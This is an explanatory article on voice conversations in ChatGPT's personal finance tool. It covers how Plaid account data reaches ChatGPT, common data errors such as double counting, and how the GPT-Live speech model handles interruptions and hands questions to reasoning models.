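# Voice conversations in ChatGPT's personal finance tool

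## What OpenAI added in November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI added spoken conversation to Finances, the part of ChatGPT that reads a user's linked bank, card, loan and investment accounts. Users can ask aloud about their income, spending, transactions and savings, and hear the answer. They can also interrupt, for example to ask about restaurants while ChatGPT is still listing the month's spending.

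The update combined ChatGPT's finance tool, which dates from May 2026, with its voice feature, which OpenAI rebuilt in July. OpenAI has published little about how the two work together, so most of what outsiders know about voice in Finances comes from its separate documents on each.

### Finances

Finances, which some reports call "ChatGPT Finance", is a personal finance tool for ChatGPT users in the United States. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps, and ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. According to OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, users can view a dashboard with cards for spending by category, upcoming payments, subscriptions, net worth and the makeup of an investment portfolio. They can also ask questions in an ordinary chat, such as "Do I have any duplicate payments?" or "How much cash should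 I keep in checking?" If users tell ChatGPT facts that bank data wouldn't show, such as that they split the rent with a partner, it saves them as financial memories and uses them in later conversations about money.

Finances only reads. ChatGPT cannot use it to move money, pay a bill, place a trade, or open or close an account.

OpenAI's launch post, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave generic advice to set a target, cut back on takeout and automate a transfer every payday. With linked accounts, it used the user's spending between 1 February and 9 May, including about $1,620 on dining and drinks and $1,250 on shopping, to work out spending caps and small cuts worth about $705 a month. OpenAI chose this example to sell the product,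 so it shows the intended use but is weak evidence of typical results. A voice feature has to cope with answers like the second one, which ran to several hundred words and two tables and would be a lot to take in by ear.

OpenAI has another product with a confusingly similar name, ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it developed with the investment bank Morgan Stanley. That product is sold to financial institutions, whereas Finances is for people who want to look at their own accounts. According to *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI is aiming it at big banks, where it will compete with a similar product from the AI company Anthropic.

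### ChatGPT Voice

ChatGPT Voice lets users talk with ChatGPT and hear it reply. They can do this in a normal chat on the web or in the iOS and Android apps, continue with the phone locked, or start a conversation from a car's screen through Apple CarPlay. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the reply also appears as text while ChatGPT speaks it. Users who lose track of the figures can read them on the screen, and they can type a question they don't want people nearby to hear.

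Users' ability to interrupt ChatGPT depends on its speech models. Since July 2026 OpenAI has offered GPT-Live, a family of full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. When they came out, Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) described users interrupting naturally and pausing without being cut off. OpenAI sees the models as a step toward voice becoming the main way people use AI.

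Voice use nearly doubled between July and 10 November, and almost everyone who talks to ChatGPT now does so through GPT-Live, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of the company's release notes. On 11 December OpenAI will retire the older Standard voice mode, which works in strict turns and transcribes the user's speech before composing a reply. Advanced, the other older mode, will remain available only for live video and screen sharing, until GPT-Live can handle those. After that date, anyone who talks to ChatGPT about their financial accounts will almost certainly be using GPT-Live.

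OpenAI states that voice conversations have the same data permissions and restrictions on actions as typed ones, so a spoken request to pay a bill through Finances should face the same limits as a typed request.

### Release history

In April 2026 OpenAI acquired the team behind Hiro, a personal finance startup. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) credits the team's expertise with speeding up development of Finances, which opened as a preview the following month. The United States is the only country OpenAI has named for any stage of the rollout so far.

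| Date in 2026 | Change | Plans | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Preview opens | Pro | Web, iOS |
| 25 June | Plus users gain access | Plus, Pro | Web, iOS, Android |
| 21 September | Credit scores and reports | Plus, Pro | Web, iOS, Android |
| 2 October | Free and Go users gain access | Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Web, iOS, Android |
| 12 November (Beijing time) | Finances in the Mac app | Unclear | macOS |
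| By 12 November (Beijing time) | Voice conversation | Unclear | Unclear |

The first two dates come from the launch post and a later update to it. Pro is ChatGPT's most expensive tier for individuals, and OpenAI said at the time that it wanted to learn from a smaller group before offering the tool to everyone. By the company's own count, more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and financial plans. The tool reached free users 20 weeks after the Pro preview.

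OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the September and October changes. Starting in September, users could connect a credit report and score from Experian, a credit bureau, and ask what was raising or lowering the score. This connection is separate from the bank link, so people can use Finances for credit alone. The score updates monthly, and ChatGPT can alert users to important changes in the report, such as a new account or address.

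OpenAI's launch post in May described account linking through Intuit, a maker of tax and accounting software, as coming soon. In late October, OpenAI's documentation still listed only Plaid and Experian as ways to connect data.

Mac users who update the ChatGPT app find Finances in the sidebar and can link accounts from there. The Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 reported the release in *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026), citing an OpenAI announcement on X. It published the article at 11:49 on 12 November Beijing time, which was the evening of 11 November in the United States.

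The same IT之家 article is the best available evidence for when voice arrived. It lists voice conversation among the features of Finances, along with stock watchlists and custom finance tools. If that list is right, American users had voice by 11 November. ChatGPT's release notes up to 30 October have no entry for it, which is consistent with a launch in early November.

That second clue is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI does not record every change to Finances promptly. Its company-wide release notes have five entries for 10 to 13 November, including one for ChatGPT Wallet, a separate product for making purchases. None concerns Finances, even though the Mac release fell within those days. In mid-November, the Finances help page still listed only web, iOS and Android as platforms. The exact day that voice went live is therefore uncertain. Watchlists and custom tools are also missing from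 the help page, so they may have arrived in the same batch.

### How much of this was new

Some people may have been able to use Finances by voice before November. On 23 September, OpenAI began letting users call on connected apps and plugins, which let ChatGPT use other services or data sources, during voice conversations. Finances resembles a connected app in some ways, since users can open it by typing @finances and disconnect it under Apps in ChatGPT's settings. If OpenAI treated it as one, subscribers could have asked for it aloud seven weeks before the Mac release.

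But OpenAI did not mention Finances in the September note or in the voice help page as it stood on 30 October, and the Finances help page has nothing about voice, so none of these documents settles the question.

Even if the September route did work, the November version may be more convenient. In a typed chat, users don't have to name the tool, since ChatGPT can draw on the linked accounts whenever a question relates to them. For plugins in general, OpenAI tells users in a voice conversation to ask ChatGPT to use the one they want. Perhaps users can now simply ask aloud how much they spent on groceries last month, and ChatGPT will consult their account data without that extra request. This is a guess from the documentation, and OpenAI has not described the change this way.

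ChatGPT already had dictation, which turns speech into text in the message box for the user to check, correct and send. Because the result is an ordinary text message, people could presumably dictate questions about their spending as soon as they had Finances. However, ChatGPT answers dictated messages in writing, so there is no spoken reply to hear or interrupt, as there is in a voice conversation.

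Voice conversations are easy to confuse with dictation, which OpenAI improved in the same month. IT之家's *ChatGPT新增“实时听写”功能* (2026) covered that change on 19 November. Words now appear on the screen while the user is still speaking rather than after recording ends, and OpenAI has dropped the ten-minute limit. The update is for all ChatGPT users worldwide, on the web, desktop and phones, and is not specific to Finances.

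Dictation is useful for questions about money because the user can correct a misheard number, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", before sending it to ChatGPT. In a voice conversation, ChatGPT responds before the user can check what it heard, and OpenAI warns that the transcript added to the chat afterward is not verbatim. However, the user can interrupt an answer to correct ChatGPT and ask follow-up questions as they think of them.

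Voice in Finances might be available to US users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, since all four include Finances and some voice use on the web, iOS and Android. However, OpenAI could have started with a smaller group.

Talk time depends on the plan. Plus users can talk for three hours in any 24, and Go users get the same with a smaller speech model. The $100-a-month version of Pro allows 15 hours, and the $200 version has no fixed cap. OpenAI limits Free users too but does not specify the amount. Most people would need far less than three hours to go over a month's spending, so these limits are unlikely to matter much for Finances outside the Free plan.

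Mac users have Finances and a form of voice, but it is less certain that they can use the two together. Voice in the desktop app is a separate mode with its own limits, and OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to start tasks and direct several AI agents at once.

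## How account data reaches ChatGPT

Finances gets most of its data through Plaid. Since voice conversations have the same data permissions as typed ones, a spoken question should use the same records.

OpenAI has described the steps that users see but little of what happens behind them. Plaid publishes much more detail because developers need it to build apps. According to a Plaid representative in American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, the ChatGPT link works the same way as Plaid's links to other companies. Plaid's general documentation is therefore a reasonable guide to Finances, although it covers what any app can request and OpenAI may request less.

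### Linking an account

To link an account, the user opens Finances and selects "Get started", then "Connect with Plaid". In Plaid's window, they choose their bank, sign in and pick the accounts they want to share, then return to ChatGPT. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 institutions, but some don't supply the data Finances needs, so a bank that works with another budgeting app may not be available in Finances.

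Meanwhile, OpenAI and Plaid exchange tokens, which are strings of characters that work like keys. Plaid's *Link overview* gives the order:

1. The app requests a temporary token from Plaid and uses it to open the window. This token expires after four hours.
2. When the user finishes, Plaid issues another temporary token for the new link.
3. The app exchanges that for a permanent access token, stores it, and includes it in every later request for the user's data.

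An access token covers one login at one institution, according to Plaid's *Token endpoints*. Someone with a checking account and a credit card under the same login can therefore share both at once, but would have to link a card from a different bank separately.

### Tokens and passwords

An access token lets OpenAI request only the data that the user agreed to share, and the user can end the connection without changing their bank password. An app that has the password itself can do almost anything the user could do on the bank's website, including send money, until the user changes the password.

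OpenAI never receives the bank password, because Plaid doesn't share it with any app. Whether Plaid gets the password depends on the bank. Many large US banks use OAuth, an industry standard for granting access without sharing a password. With these banks, Plaid sends the user to the bank's website or app to sign in, and the bank gives Plaid a token. With some other banks, Plaid asks for the password in its own window but doesn't store it. With the rest, it stores the username and password and uses them to collect the data.

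Users who signed in on their bank's own site or app can assume that Plaid doesn't have their password. For them, Plaid holds only an identifier that lets it reconnect on a schedule. Other users may have given Plaid their password. According to Plaid's *OAuth guide*, a bank that is still switching to OAuth may have some customers on the old system and some on the new one. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice also suggests that some Finances users type passwords into Plaid's window. OpenAI advises people whose login fails to check their capitalization, because Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even if the bank does not.

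Permission can also expire. Capital One and PNC require customers to renew it once a year. Bank of America is moving existing Plaid connections to a new system during 2026, and customers must approve the link again or lose it. When a connection fails, Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync, so a user who hasn't noticed could ask about this month's spending and get an answer based on old records.

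Chase customers who want to share less data must change the setting in Chase's Security Center. If they unlink the account in an app and link it again with the same login, their earlier choices carry over.

### What ChatGPT can read

OpenAI says ChatGPT can read the balances, transactions, investments and debts in linked accounts, but not the full account numbers. Plaid's standard transaction data includes only the last two to four characters of an account number, which is usually enough to tell one card from another.

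OpenAI hasn't published a list of the details it receives for each transaction. According to Plaid's developer reference, *Transactions*, a typical record can contain the amount, date, merchant and category, and whether the purchase took place online or in a store. Records of in-store purchases, especially at large chains, may also include the store's address. If OpenAI receives the standard record, ChatGPT could work out where some users shop and on which days.

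Banks don't all share the same data. One may provide balances but not a full transaction history, and another may leave out a loan's interest rate or due date. Without interest rates, ChatGPT can add up a user's debts but can't identify which one costs the most to keep.

The ban on moving money applies only to Finances. Bonk (2026) reports in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's agents can make purchases for the user with Wallet.

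### Syncing and categories

The first sync usually takes a few minutes, but occasionally several hours. Apps can fetch the latest 30 days from Plaid before the older history is ready. If OpenAI does this, ChatGPT could answer a question asked in the first few minutes based on one month of data.

When a user links an account, the app chooses how many days of transaction history to request. Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions* gives a default of 90 days and a maximum of 730, and some banks provide less than the app requests. OpenAI hasn't said how much it requests. The sample savings plan in its launch post covered 98 days of spending, which may mean it requests more than the default, but a marketing example is weak evidence of that.

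The choice affects which bills ChatGPT can find. With only 90 days of history, it would have no record of an insurance premium the user paid ten months ago. Plaid recommends at least 180 days for apps that use its tool for detecting recurring payments. The gap shrinks over time because Plaid keeps each new transaction as long as the account remains linked.

After the first sync, Plaid typically checks each bank for new transactions one to four times a day. When it finds any, it notifies the app, which then collects the changes. Apps can also pay Plaid to check on demand, but OpenAI hasn't said whether a question in ChatGPT triggers this. The Finances page shows when the accounts last synced.

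The transactions then need readable names and categories. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer calls bank descriptions "fragmented, inconsistent, and often cryptic" (Robinson, 2026). In an example from Plaid's *Introducing a new categorization taxonomy and category list*, the bank's text for a streaming subscription is "HLU*Hulu 1541146425727-U HULU.COM/BILLCA". Plaid shortens this to "Hulu" and files it under entertainment, with a more detailed label for TV and movies.

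Plaid supplies a merchant name for about 97% of transactions that have a merchant, and a category for about 95% of all transactions. These figures don't measure how often the labels are correct. Plaid also attaches a confidence level to each category. "Very high" means more than 98% confidence and "high" means more than 90%, but "medium" and "low" have no figure.

In December 2025, Plaid introduced a new model for assigning categories. Plaid (2025) reported that it was up to 10% more accurate on broad categories and up to 20% more accurate on detailed ones. For example, it can label a driver's earnings from DoorDash and Lyft as gig income rather than "other income". Plaid didn't give the old model's accuracy, so it's unclear from these percentages how many labels are still wrong. According to Plaid's *Personal Finance Category migration guide*, apps that already used Plaid's categories have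 to opt in to the new detailed labels, but most get the accuracy improvements automatically.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT categorizes the data after the user links an account, but does not explain how much of this Plaid has already done. The sample savings plan had a group called "Subscriptions & bills" that included streaming, which Plaid would file under entertainment. OpenAI therefore probably uses its own groups, perhaps starting from Plaid's labels. ChatGPT builds the dashboard from the results and leaves out any card for which it has too little data.

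### Credit reports from Experian

Users connect their credit data separately, by filling in an Experian form to verify their identity and authorize access. OpenAI tells users to enter personal details and verification codes in that form, not in the conversation, which presumably rules out reading them aloud to ChatGPT. Connecting credit data doesn't affect the user's credit score.

The score is a VantageScore 3.0, which runs from 300 to 850. A higher number means the person is more likely to repay their debts. The three main US credit bureaus developed this scoring model, but only some lenders use it, so a mortgage lender may see a different score from the one in ChatGPT. The report lists accounts, balances, credit limits, payment history and inquiries from lenders. Users can also ask about their utilization (the share of their available credit they are using) and which card contributes most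 to it.

The monthly credit report shows the balances that lenders last gave Experian. If the user has also linked a card through Plaid, ChatGPT can therefore have two balances for it, and the one from the credit report may be weeks old. Someone who paid off a card on Monday and asks on Wednesday what they owe could hear the old balance if ChatGPT uses the credit report. OpenAI advises users to compare the dates.

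ChatGPT can explain what is in the report but cannot correct it. Users who find an account they don't recognize, or suspect identity theft, have to contact Experian themselves.

### What users add themselves

Users can tell ChatGPT about plans and agreements with other people that don't appear in their bank records, and ChatGPT can save these as financial memories. For example, if a user's parents lent them money for a deposit, the bank may show a transfer from the parents, but it can't show that the user has to pay it back. The user can tell ChatGPT how much they still owe. They can also tell it about a goal, such as buying a car early next year, or the minimum balance they want to keep in checking.

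Financial memories can also fill gaps in the linked data. Users can describe a property, a private loan or an account that Plaid doesn't support. If ChatGPT miscategorizes a transaction, users can correct the category and ask ChatGPT to remember the correction.

Unlike a linked balance, a debt saved in ChatGPT's memory doesn't update when the user makes a payment. Someone who has repaid half of the loan from their parents would presumably need to tell ChatGPT, or it could keep using the original amount. OpenAI also hasn't explained whether the dashboard's net worth card includes debts that are saved only in memory. If it doesn't, the card could show a higher net worth than ChatGPT gives when asked.

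### Errors in the data

The records can be incomplete or wrong before ChatGPT starts on an answer. The simplest cause is an account that the user hasn't linked. ChatGPT can't count purchases on an unlinked card or see what someone bought with cash. Some accounts can't be linked at all. Capital One, for example, doesn't let customers link credit cards with overdue payments, so a person who asks for help with debt may be unable to link the card that worries them most.

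Delays cause other gaps. A transaction can appear on the bank's website before Plaid has fetched it, according to Plaid's support article *Do the transactions get and transactions sync endpoints provide real time data*. Plaid checks one to four times a day, so ChatGPT may not have a lunchtime purchase by the evening. This rarely matters for a review of last month, but it does when someone asks aloud in a store whether they can afford a jacket.

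New card purchases usually start as pending charges. A charge posts once the money has moved, which typically takes one to five business days and in rare cases up to fourteen, according to Plaid's *Transaction states*. The amount can change in that time. A restaurant charge may go up when the restaurant adds the tip, and a hold from a hotel or gas station may disappear. Capital One and USAA don't send Plaid any pending charges, so their customers' newest purchases are missing until they post.

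When a charge posts, Plaid removes the pending record and adds a new one. An app that adds the new record but keeps the old one will count the purchase twice. The date can also change, so a purchase made on 30 October may post on 3 November and count towards either month's spending, depending on which date the app uses.

Refunds and repayments from friends can distort totals too. Suppose a user buys a $200 coat and returns it. If the app ignores the refund, it overstates their spending by $200, and if it treats the refund as income, it overstates their income as well. Someone who pays $120 for dinner and gets $60 back from a friend has spent a net $60, but the friend's payment may look like an unrelated deposit.

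Transactions can also have unclear merchants or wrong categories. Checks and transfers often have no merchant name. Even when the name is clear, the record of a purchase at a store that sells many things usually shows only the total. OpenAI's sample plan counted Target under shopping, though a Target receipt may be mostly groceries. A user who buys their weekly food there could hear that they spend little on groceries and far too much on shopping.

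### How double counting changes the answer

Transfers and credit card payments can cause much larger errors. When a user pays a card bill from their checking account, the purchases on the card are already in their records, so counting the payment as well makes the same spending appear twice. OpenAI lists this among the reasons a spending breakdown may look wrong, but doesn't say how often it happens.

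In an invented example, a person has linked their checking account, savings account and credit card. In one month, they receive $4,000 of pay in checking and spend $2,600 on the card, which had no balance at the start of the month. Before the month ends, they pay the $2,600 card bill from checking and move another $500 to savings. They have no other spending.

| Transaction | Correct spending | Spending with double counting |
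|---|---|---|
| Card purchases | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Card payment from checking | $0 | $2,600 |
| Transfer to savings | $0 | $500 |
| Total spending | $2,600 | $5,700 |
| Pay minus spending | $1,400 | −$1,700 |

If this person asks "How much did I save?", the answer should be $1,400, which is the $500 in savings plus the $900 still in checking, or just $500 if they use "save" to mean only the money they put into savings. With double counting, ChatGPT would say they had overspent by $1,700. The arithmetic would be correct, so a better reasoning model would make the same mistake if it received only the total of $5,700.

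An app can avoid this with the data Plaid provides. Plaid records money leaving an account as a positive amount and money coming in as negative. The card payment appears as $2,600 in checking and −$2,600 on the card, and the transfer as $500 in checking and −$500 in savings. If the app adds up everything except the pay, each pair cancels out and the total is $2,600, whereas adding only the positive amounts gives $5,700.

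The pairs cancel only when the user has linked both accounts. If this person hadn't linked the card, ChatGPT would have a record of the card payment but not of the purchases. Ignoring the payment would give spending of $0 and savings of $4,000, so ChatGPT should count it as spending. To get the total right, ChatGPT needs information about which accounts are missing as well as what each transaction was for.

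Users can check a total by asking ChatGPT which transactions it included. In a voice conversation, someone who hears that they spent $5,700 after being paid $4,000 can interrupt and ask whether the total includes the card payment. A smaller error, such as miscounting a $60 repayment from a friend, would be much harder to notice by ear.

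## How ChatGPT Voice listens, handles interruptions and finds an answer

Two AI models probably handle a spoken question about spending. GPT-Live, the speech model, listens and talks. When a question needs a search, a plugin or careful reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a reasoning model and then speaks the result. OpenAI has described this arrangement for ChatGPT Voice in general but not for Finances.

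### Three designs for spoken conversation

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the results slow and stilted. Each model had to wait for the one before it, so the delays added up. The language model also received only the words. If a user asks "I spent *how* much?" in alarm, the transcript doesn't capture the alarm, and the reply may just repeat the figure.

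Before a chained system can reply, a small separate model called a turn detector has to estimate when the user has finished talking. The much larger language model can't start until the detector signals that the turn is over. If the estimate is too early, ChatGPT cuts the user off, and if it is too late, the reply feels sluggish. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, describe this problem in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*.

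Suppose someone says "How much did I spend on eating out last month", pauses for a second, and adds "not counting the work trip". A detector that waits for 0.7 seconds of silence would treat the first half as the whole question, and ChatGPT would talk over the second half. Waiting 1.5 seconds would catch the whole question but add 1.5 seconds to every other reply, even when the speaker had obviously finished. These timings are invented, but any fixed wait involves the same trade-off.

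Advanced, ChatGPT's next voice mode, replaced the chain with a single model that takes in and produces speech. This removed two handovers and kept details of the voice that a transcript would lose. However, the model still worked in turns and needed a detector. OpenAI says the detector relied on silence, so a short pause or background noise could make ChatGPT reply at the wrong moment.

Some detectors also consider the speaker's words. Developers using OpenAI's turn-based speech models can select one called "semantic_vad" (VAD stands for voice activity detection), which appears in the sample settings in OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*. It can tell that a sentence ending in "not counting the" is probably unfinished, but it still has to guess whether the speaker is done before the model can reply.

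GPT-Live receives and produces audio continuously, with no turn detector between the user and the model. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can therefore wait through a one-second silence, and if it starts to answer too soon, it can stop when the user continues.

| Design | ChatGPT mode | What goes in and out | How it judges that the user has finished | Where delay arises |
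|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three models | Original voice mode, Standard | Speech in, text between the models, speech out | Turn detector | Detector's wait, then three models in sequence |
| Turn-taking speech model | Advanced | Speech in, speech out, one turn at a time | Turn detector based on silence | Detector's wait, then one model |
| Full-duplex speech model | Live | Continuous speech in both directions | The speech model reconsiders many times a second | Network, speech model and any handover to a reasoning model |

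Others built full-duplex models before OpenAI did. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, traces the approach to Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai introduced in 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia built its PersonaPlex model on Moshi and released it in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, had also paired a model that talks with another that reasons in the background. OpenAI mostly added scale, since more than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

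A continuous conversation is harder to run than one made of separate turns, because a late slice of live audio makes an audible gap, whereas the user may not notice if a complete reply arrives a fraction of a second late. OpenAI therefore gave audio its own path, separate from searches and other tools, so a slow lookup delays its own result without making the voice stutter. Uberti and Malkani also report that OpenAI rewrote the software that delivers the audio. The new system is at least as smooth as the old system's median in all but the worst 5% of cases.

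They also shortened the start of a call. The phone and the server used to need six round trips of messages before audio could start, and now need one. This saves half a second on a connection where a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, which is minor in a long conversation but noticeable when somebody opens the app to ask a single question about their balance.

### What happens when the user interrupts

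While ChatGPT is reading out a list of expenses, the microphone may pick up a new question, an "mm-hm", a cough, or a remark to someone else in the room. Only some of these should make ChatGPT stop talking. Stopping at every sound would make it tiring to use, but it would talk over the user if it waited for a complete sentence.

GPT-Live processes the incoming and outgoing audio together in one model. This should help because the same sound can mean different things depending on what ChatGPT has just said. "Right" halfway through a list usually means "go on", while "right" after "Do you want October or November?" is the start of an answer. OpenAI has not published a rule for telling these cases apart, and there may be no explicit one, since the model could have learned the distinction from examples.

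ChatGPT Voice still makes mistakes. OpenAI says on its help page that background noise, overlapping speech, network conditions and microphone settings can affect what ChatGPT picks up. Live works best with one person and may respond when people are talking to each other. If a couple is going through their spending together and one says to the other, "We should cancel that," Live could give an unwanted reply.

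OpenAI suggests headphones, a quieter room or, on an iPhone, the Voice Isolation microphone setting. Users can also ask ChatGPT at the start to wait until they want a response, though a long pause or another voice may still trigger one. Muting the microphone is safer for a private discussion in the middle of a conversation.

#### Stopping the speech

GPT-Live stops talking when it detects a real interruption. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, lists this among the things the model does by itself, with no turn detection in the developer's app. In a chained system, the developer's app has to coordinate the parts by noticing the user's voice, canceling the language model's unfinished reply and throwing away any speech the synthesizer has already made.

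OpenAI's safety system can also cut ChatGPT's speech short, so ChatGPT may stop talking even when the user hasn't interrupted it. The system checks the conversation as it unfolds and can steer the model to a different reply, add a warning or end the call in higher-risk cases.

#### Keeping track of what the user heard

A server can produce speech faster than a phone plays it. For example, ChatGPT might already have sent the phone a spoken list of five spending categories when the user interrupts after the second. If the user then asks "How much was that last one?", they mean the second category, but a model whose record contains the full list could answer with the fifth.

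For its turn-based speech models, OpenAI gives developers a command that removes the part of a spoken message that the user didn't hear. The command also deletes the server's text transcript of that message, so that no unheard words remain in the model's context for its next reply.

The advice for GPT-Live is less specific. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* tells developers to separately track the transcript, the audio that has been played, and the progress of any background task. ChatGPT presumably does something similar, but OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT handles the unheard part of a reply.

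The user may also have read a figure on the screen just before interrupting. Uberti and Malkani say that OpenAI tries to keep the displayed reply coherent when the user speaks in the middle of it, so the chat is a poor guide to the exact moment of the interruption.

#### Carrying the topic over

An instruction such as "No, leave out the work trip" makes sense only as a change to an earlier request. GPT-Live can connect the two because it keeps the conversation in its context. But other parts of ChatGPT, including the chat display, need separate messages from the user and the assistant, and overlapping speech doesn't divide cleanly into messages.

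OpenAI's server builds the messages as the audio arrives, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message stays provisional, so its text, timing and even speaker can change as more speech comes in. Once one speaker has held the floor for long enough, the server finalizes the message. Finalizing too early could split "leave out the work trip" into two fragments, while waiting too long would delay the features that depend on the transcript.

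GPT-Live can say "mhmm" or "got it" while the user is talking, and the server often leaves these short acknowledgments out of the list of messages. If ChatGPT says "got it" after "My rent is going up to fifteen fifty", it is responding to speech but may still have the wrong number.

The model can hold only a limited amount of context. When a long conversation nears that limit, OpenAI's system makes a shorter version of it, loads that into a second copy of the model and switches over while the first copy is still talking. Uberti and Malkani say users hear no break, but they don't say which details the shorter version keeps. An instruction given 40 minutes earlier, such as "ignore anything I bought for work", could in principle be lost, so it may be worth repeating before asking for an important total.

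### Tests of full-duplex speech

The most relevant published figures come from OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announced GPT-Live-1's release to outside developers. On Full Duplex Bench, a set of tests for models that listen while they speak, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, OpenAI's turn-based speech model. The evaluations cover pauses, turn-taking, interruptions, background speech, speech meant for another person, and backchannels, the small sounds people make to show they are listening.

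Another of OpenAI's evaluations is closer to what a Finances user would do. Testers gave the model spoken requests that contained pauses, hesitations and self-corrections and required it to use a tool. They measured whether it made the right sequence of tool calls and how well its spoken answer matched what the person had meant. A request to find last month's restaurant spending, with a correction about a work trip halfway through, would fit this test. But the test covers general tool use, and a good score wouldn't show that ChatGPT can find the right bank transactions.

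OpenAI also tested GPT-Live-1 on Tau3, a benchmark of spoken customer service, where it ranked first when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort. Tau3 includes only 97 banking tasks, which require looking up information and using account tools, so one more success or failure changes the banking score by about a percentage point. In these tasks, the model acts as a bank's support agent, which is quite different from explaining a person's own spending across several banks.

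In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced 75.7% of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. In early tests at Speak, a language-learning company, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did. Language learners often pause to search for words, so the gain may be smaller for someone asking about a phone bill.

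All of this evidence should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI chose and ran most of the tests, and at the July launch it compared GPT-Live only with its own older voice mode. It also hadn't disclosed GPT-Live's response time in milliseconds. The figures are good evidence that GPT-Live handles pauses and interruptions better than what it replaced, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with rivals such as Google's Gemini Live.

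### How a reasoning model finds the answer

In Advanced, one model did both the talking and the answering, and a model that has to respond within a fraction of a second has little time to work out an answer. Willison (2026), a software developer who tried GPT-Live for a few weeks before launch, notes in his blog post *8th July 2026* that the old voice mode used a model from the era of GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so people who talked to ChatGPT got answers from a much older model than people who typed.

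GPT-Live handles small talk and simple exchanges itself, and delegates questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or tools to a reasoning model. While that model works, GPT-Live can tell the user that it is checking, answer a side question or listen to a correction. When the result arrives, GPT-Live brings it into the conversation.

GPT-Live-1 did much better than Advanced on hard questions. With high reasoning effort, it scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 45.3% for Advanced. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, it scored 75.2% against 0.7%. As *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out, the biggest gains came on tasks that went to the reasoning model. These gains don't show that GPT-Live itself is good at science or searching.

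Delegation takes time, so OpenAI tries to do part of the work in advance. When a voice conversation starts, the server opens a session with the reasoning model, has it process the context so far, and keeps the session available for the rest of the conversation. When the user asks a hard question, the reasoning model has less to process before it can start.

The wait still depends on the task. A single search of a month's transactions might be quick, whereas a savings plan could need several rounds of lookups and calculations. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that GPT-Live can keep the conversation going only briefly, so users will still notice a very slow answer. OpenAI adjusts the amount of reasoning, the output length and the number of tool exchanges to get results sooner. The company hasn't published how it sets these for Finances, or whether a spoken question gets less reasoning than the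 same question in text.

GPT-Live also has to determine when to consult the reasoning model. In the version for developers, the app maker specifies this in a prompt, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT presumably has its own similar instructions. For a question about account data, GPT-Live would have to delegate at least the first lookup, because last month's spending isn't in its training data. For a follow-up such as "So is that more than my rent?", it might do the comparison itself using figures already in the conversation.

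The spoken answer may be much shorter than a typed one. In sample code for developers, OpenAI tells the background model to reply in "two short spoken sentences" before GPT-Live speaks. If ChatGPT works similarly, the sample savings plan in OpenAI's launch post would be cut to a total and perhaps one suggestion, and the user could then ask for the details.

Each model also has its own safety training. According to GPT-Live's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, delegated work reflects the training of whichever model does it. So if a user asks whether to put their savings into one stock, the caution in the answer may come mainly from the reasoning model, and could change when OpenAI replaces that model.

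### Which models do the work, and for how long

At launch in July, GPT-Live used GPT-5.5 in the background. Users of GPT-Live-1 could select Instant for quick replies, or Medium or High to give the model more time. On 9 September, OpenAI replaced these three settings with the controls used in text chat, which let users pick a model and a reasoning level. At that point, Voice offered GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan.

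On 14 September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning setting when a question looked hard. If Voice follows the same rule, someone who leaves the setting on Instant will get a quick answer to a spoken question about debt repayment, even if the question deserves longer thought. For a more considered answer, they would need to change the setting before or during the conversation.

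OpenAI has since replaced the text models again, introducing GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats for paying users on 7 October and later GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. MacRumors (2026) reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Chat tab on 23 November. Since Voice shares its model controls with text chat, these newer models probably work behind it too. In its September article *刚刚，ChatGPT能“开口干活”了*, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) had already described Astra, Sol and Luna as a family of models behind Voice. OpenAI's voice help page doesn't name the current background model.

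On 15 October, OpenAI also replaced the speech models GPT-Live-1 and its mini version with GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, respectively. The new versions have more natural accents across languages and use a wider range of short phrases to tell the user that they are searching. OpenAI didn't announce any improvement in how they handle interruptions or numbers, and the test results above are for GPT-Live-1.

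Plus and Pro users now get GPT-Live-1.1, while Free and Go users get Quip. Go users had the larger model from July until the September changes.

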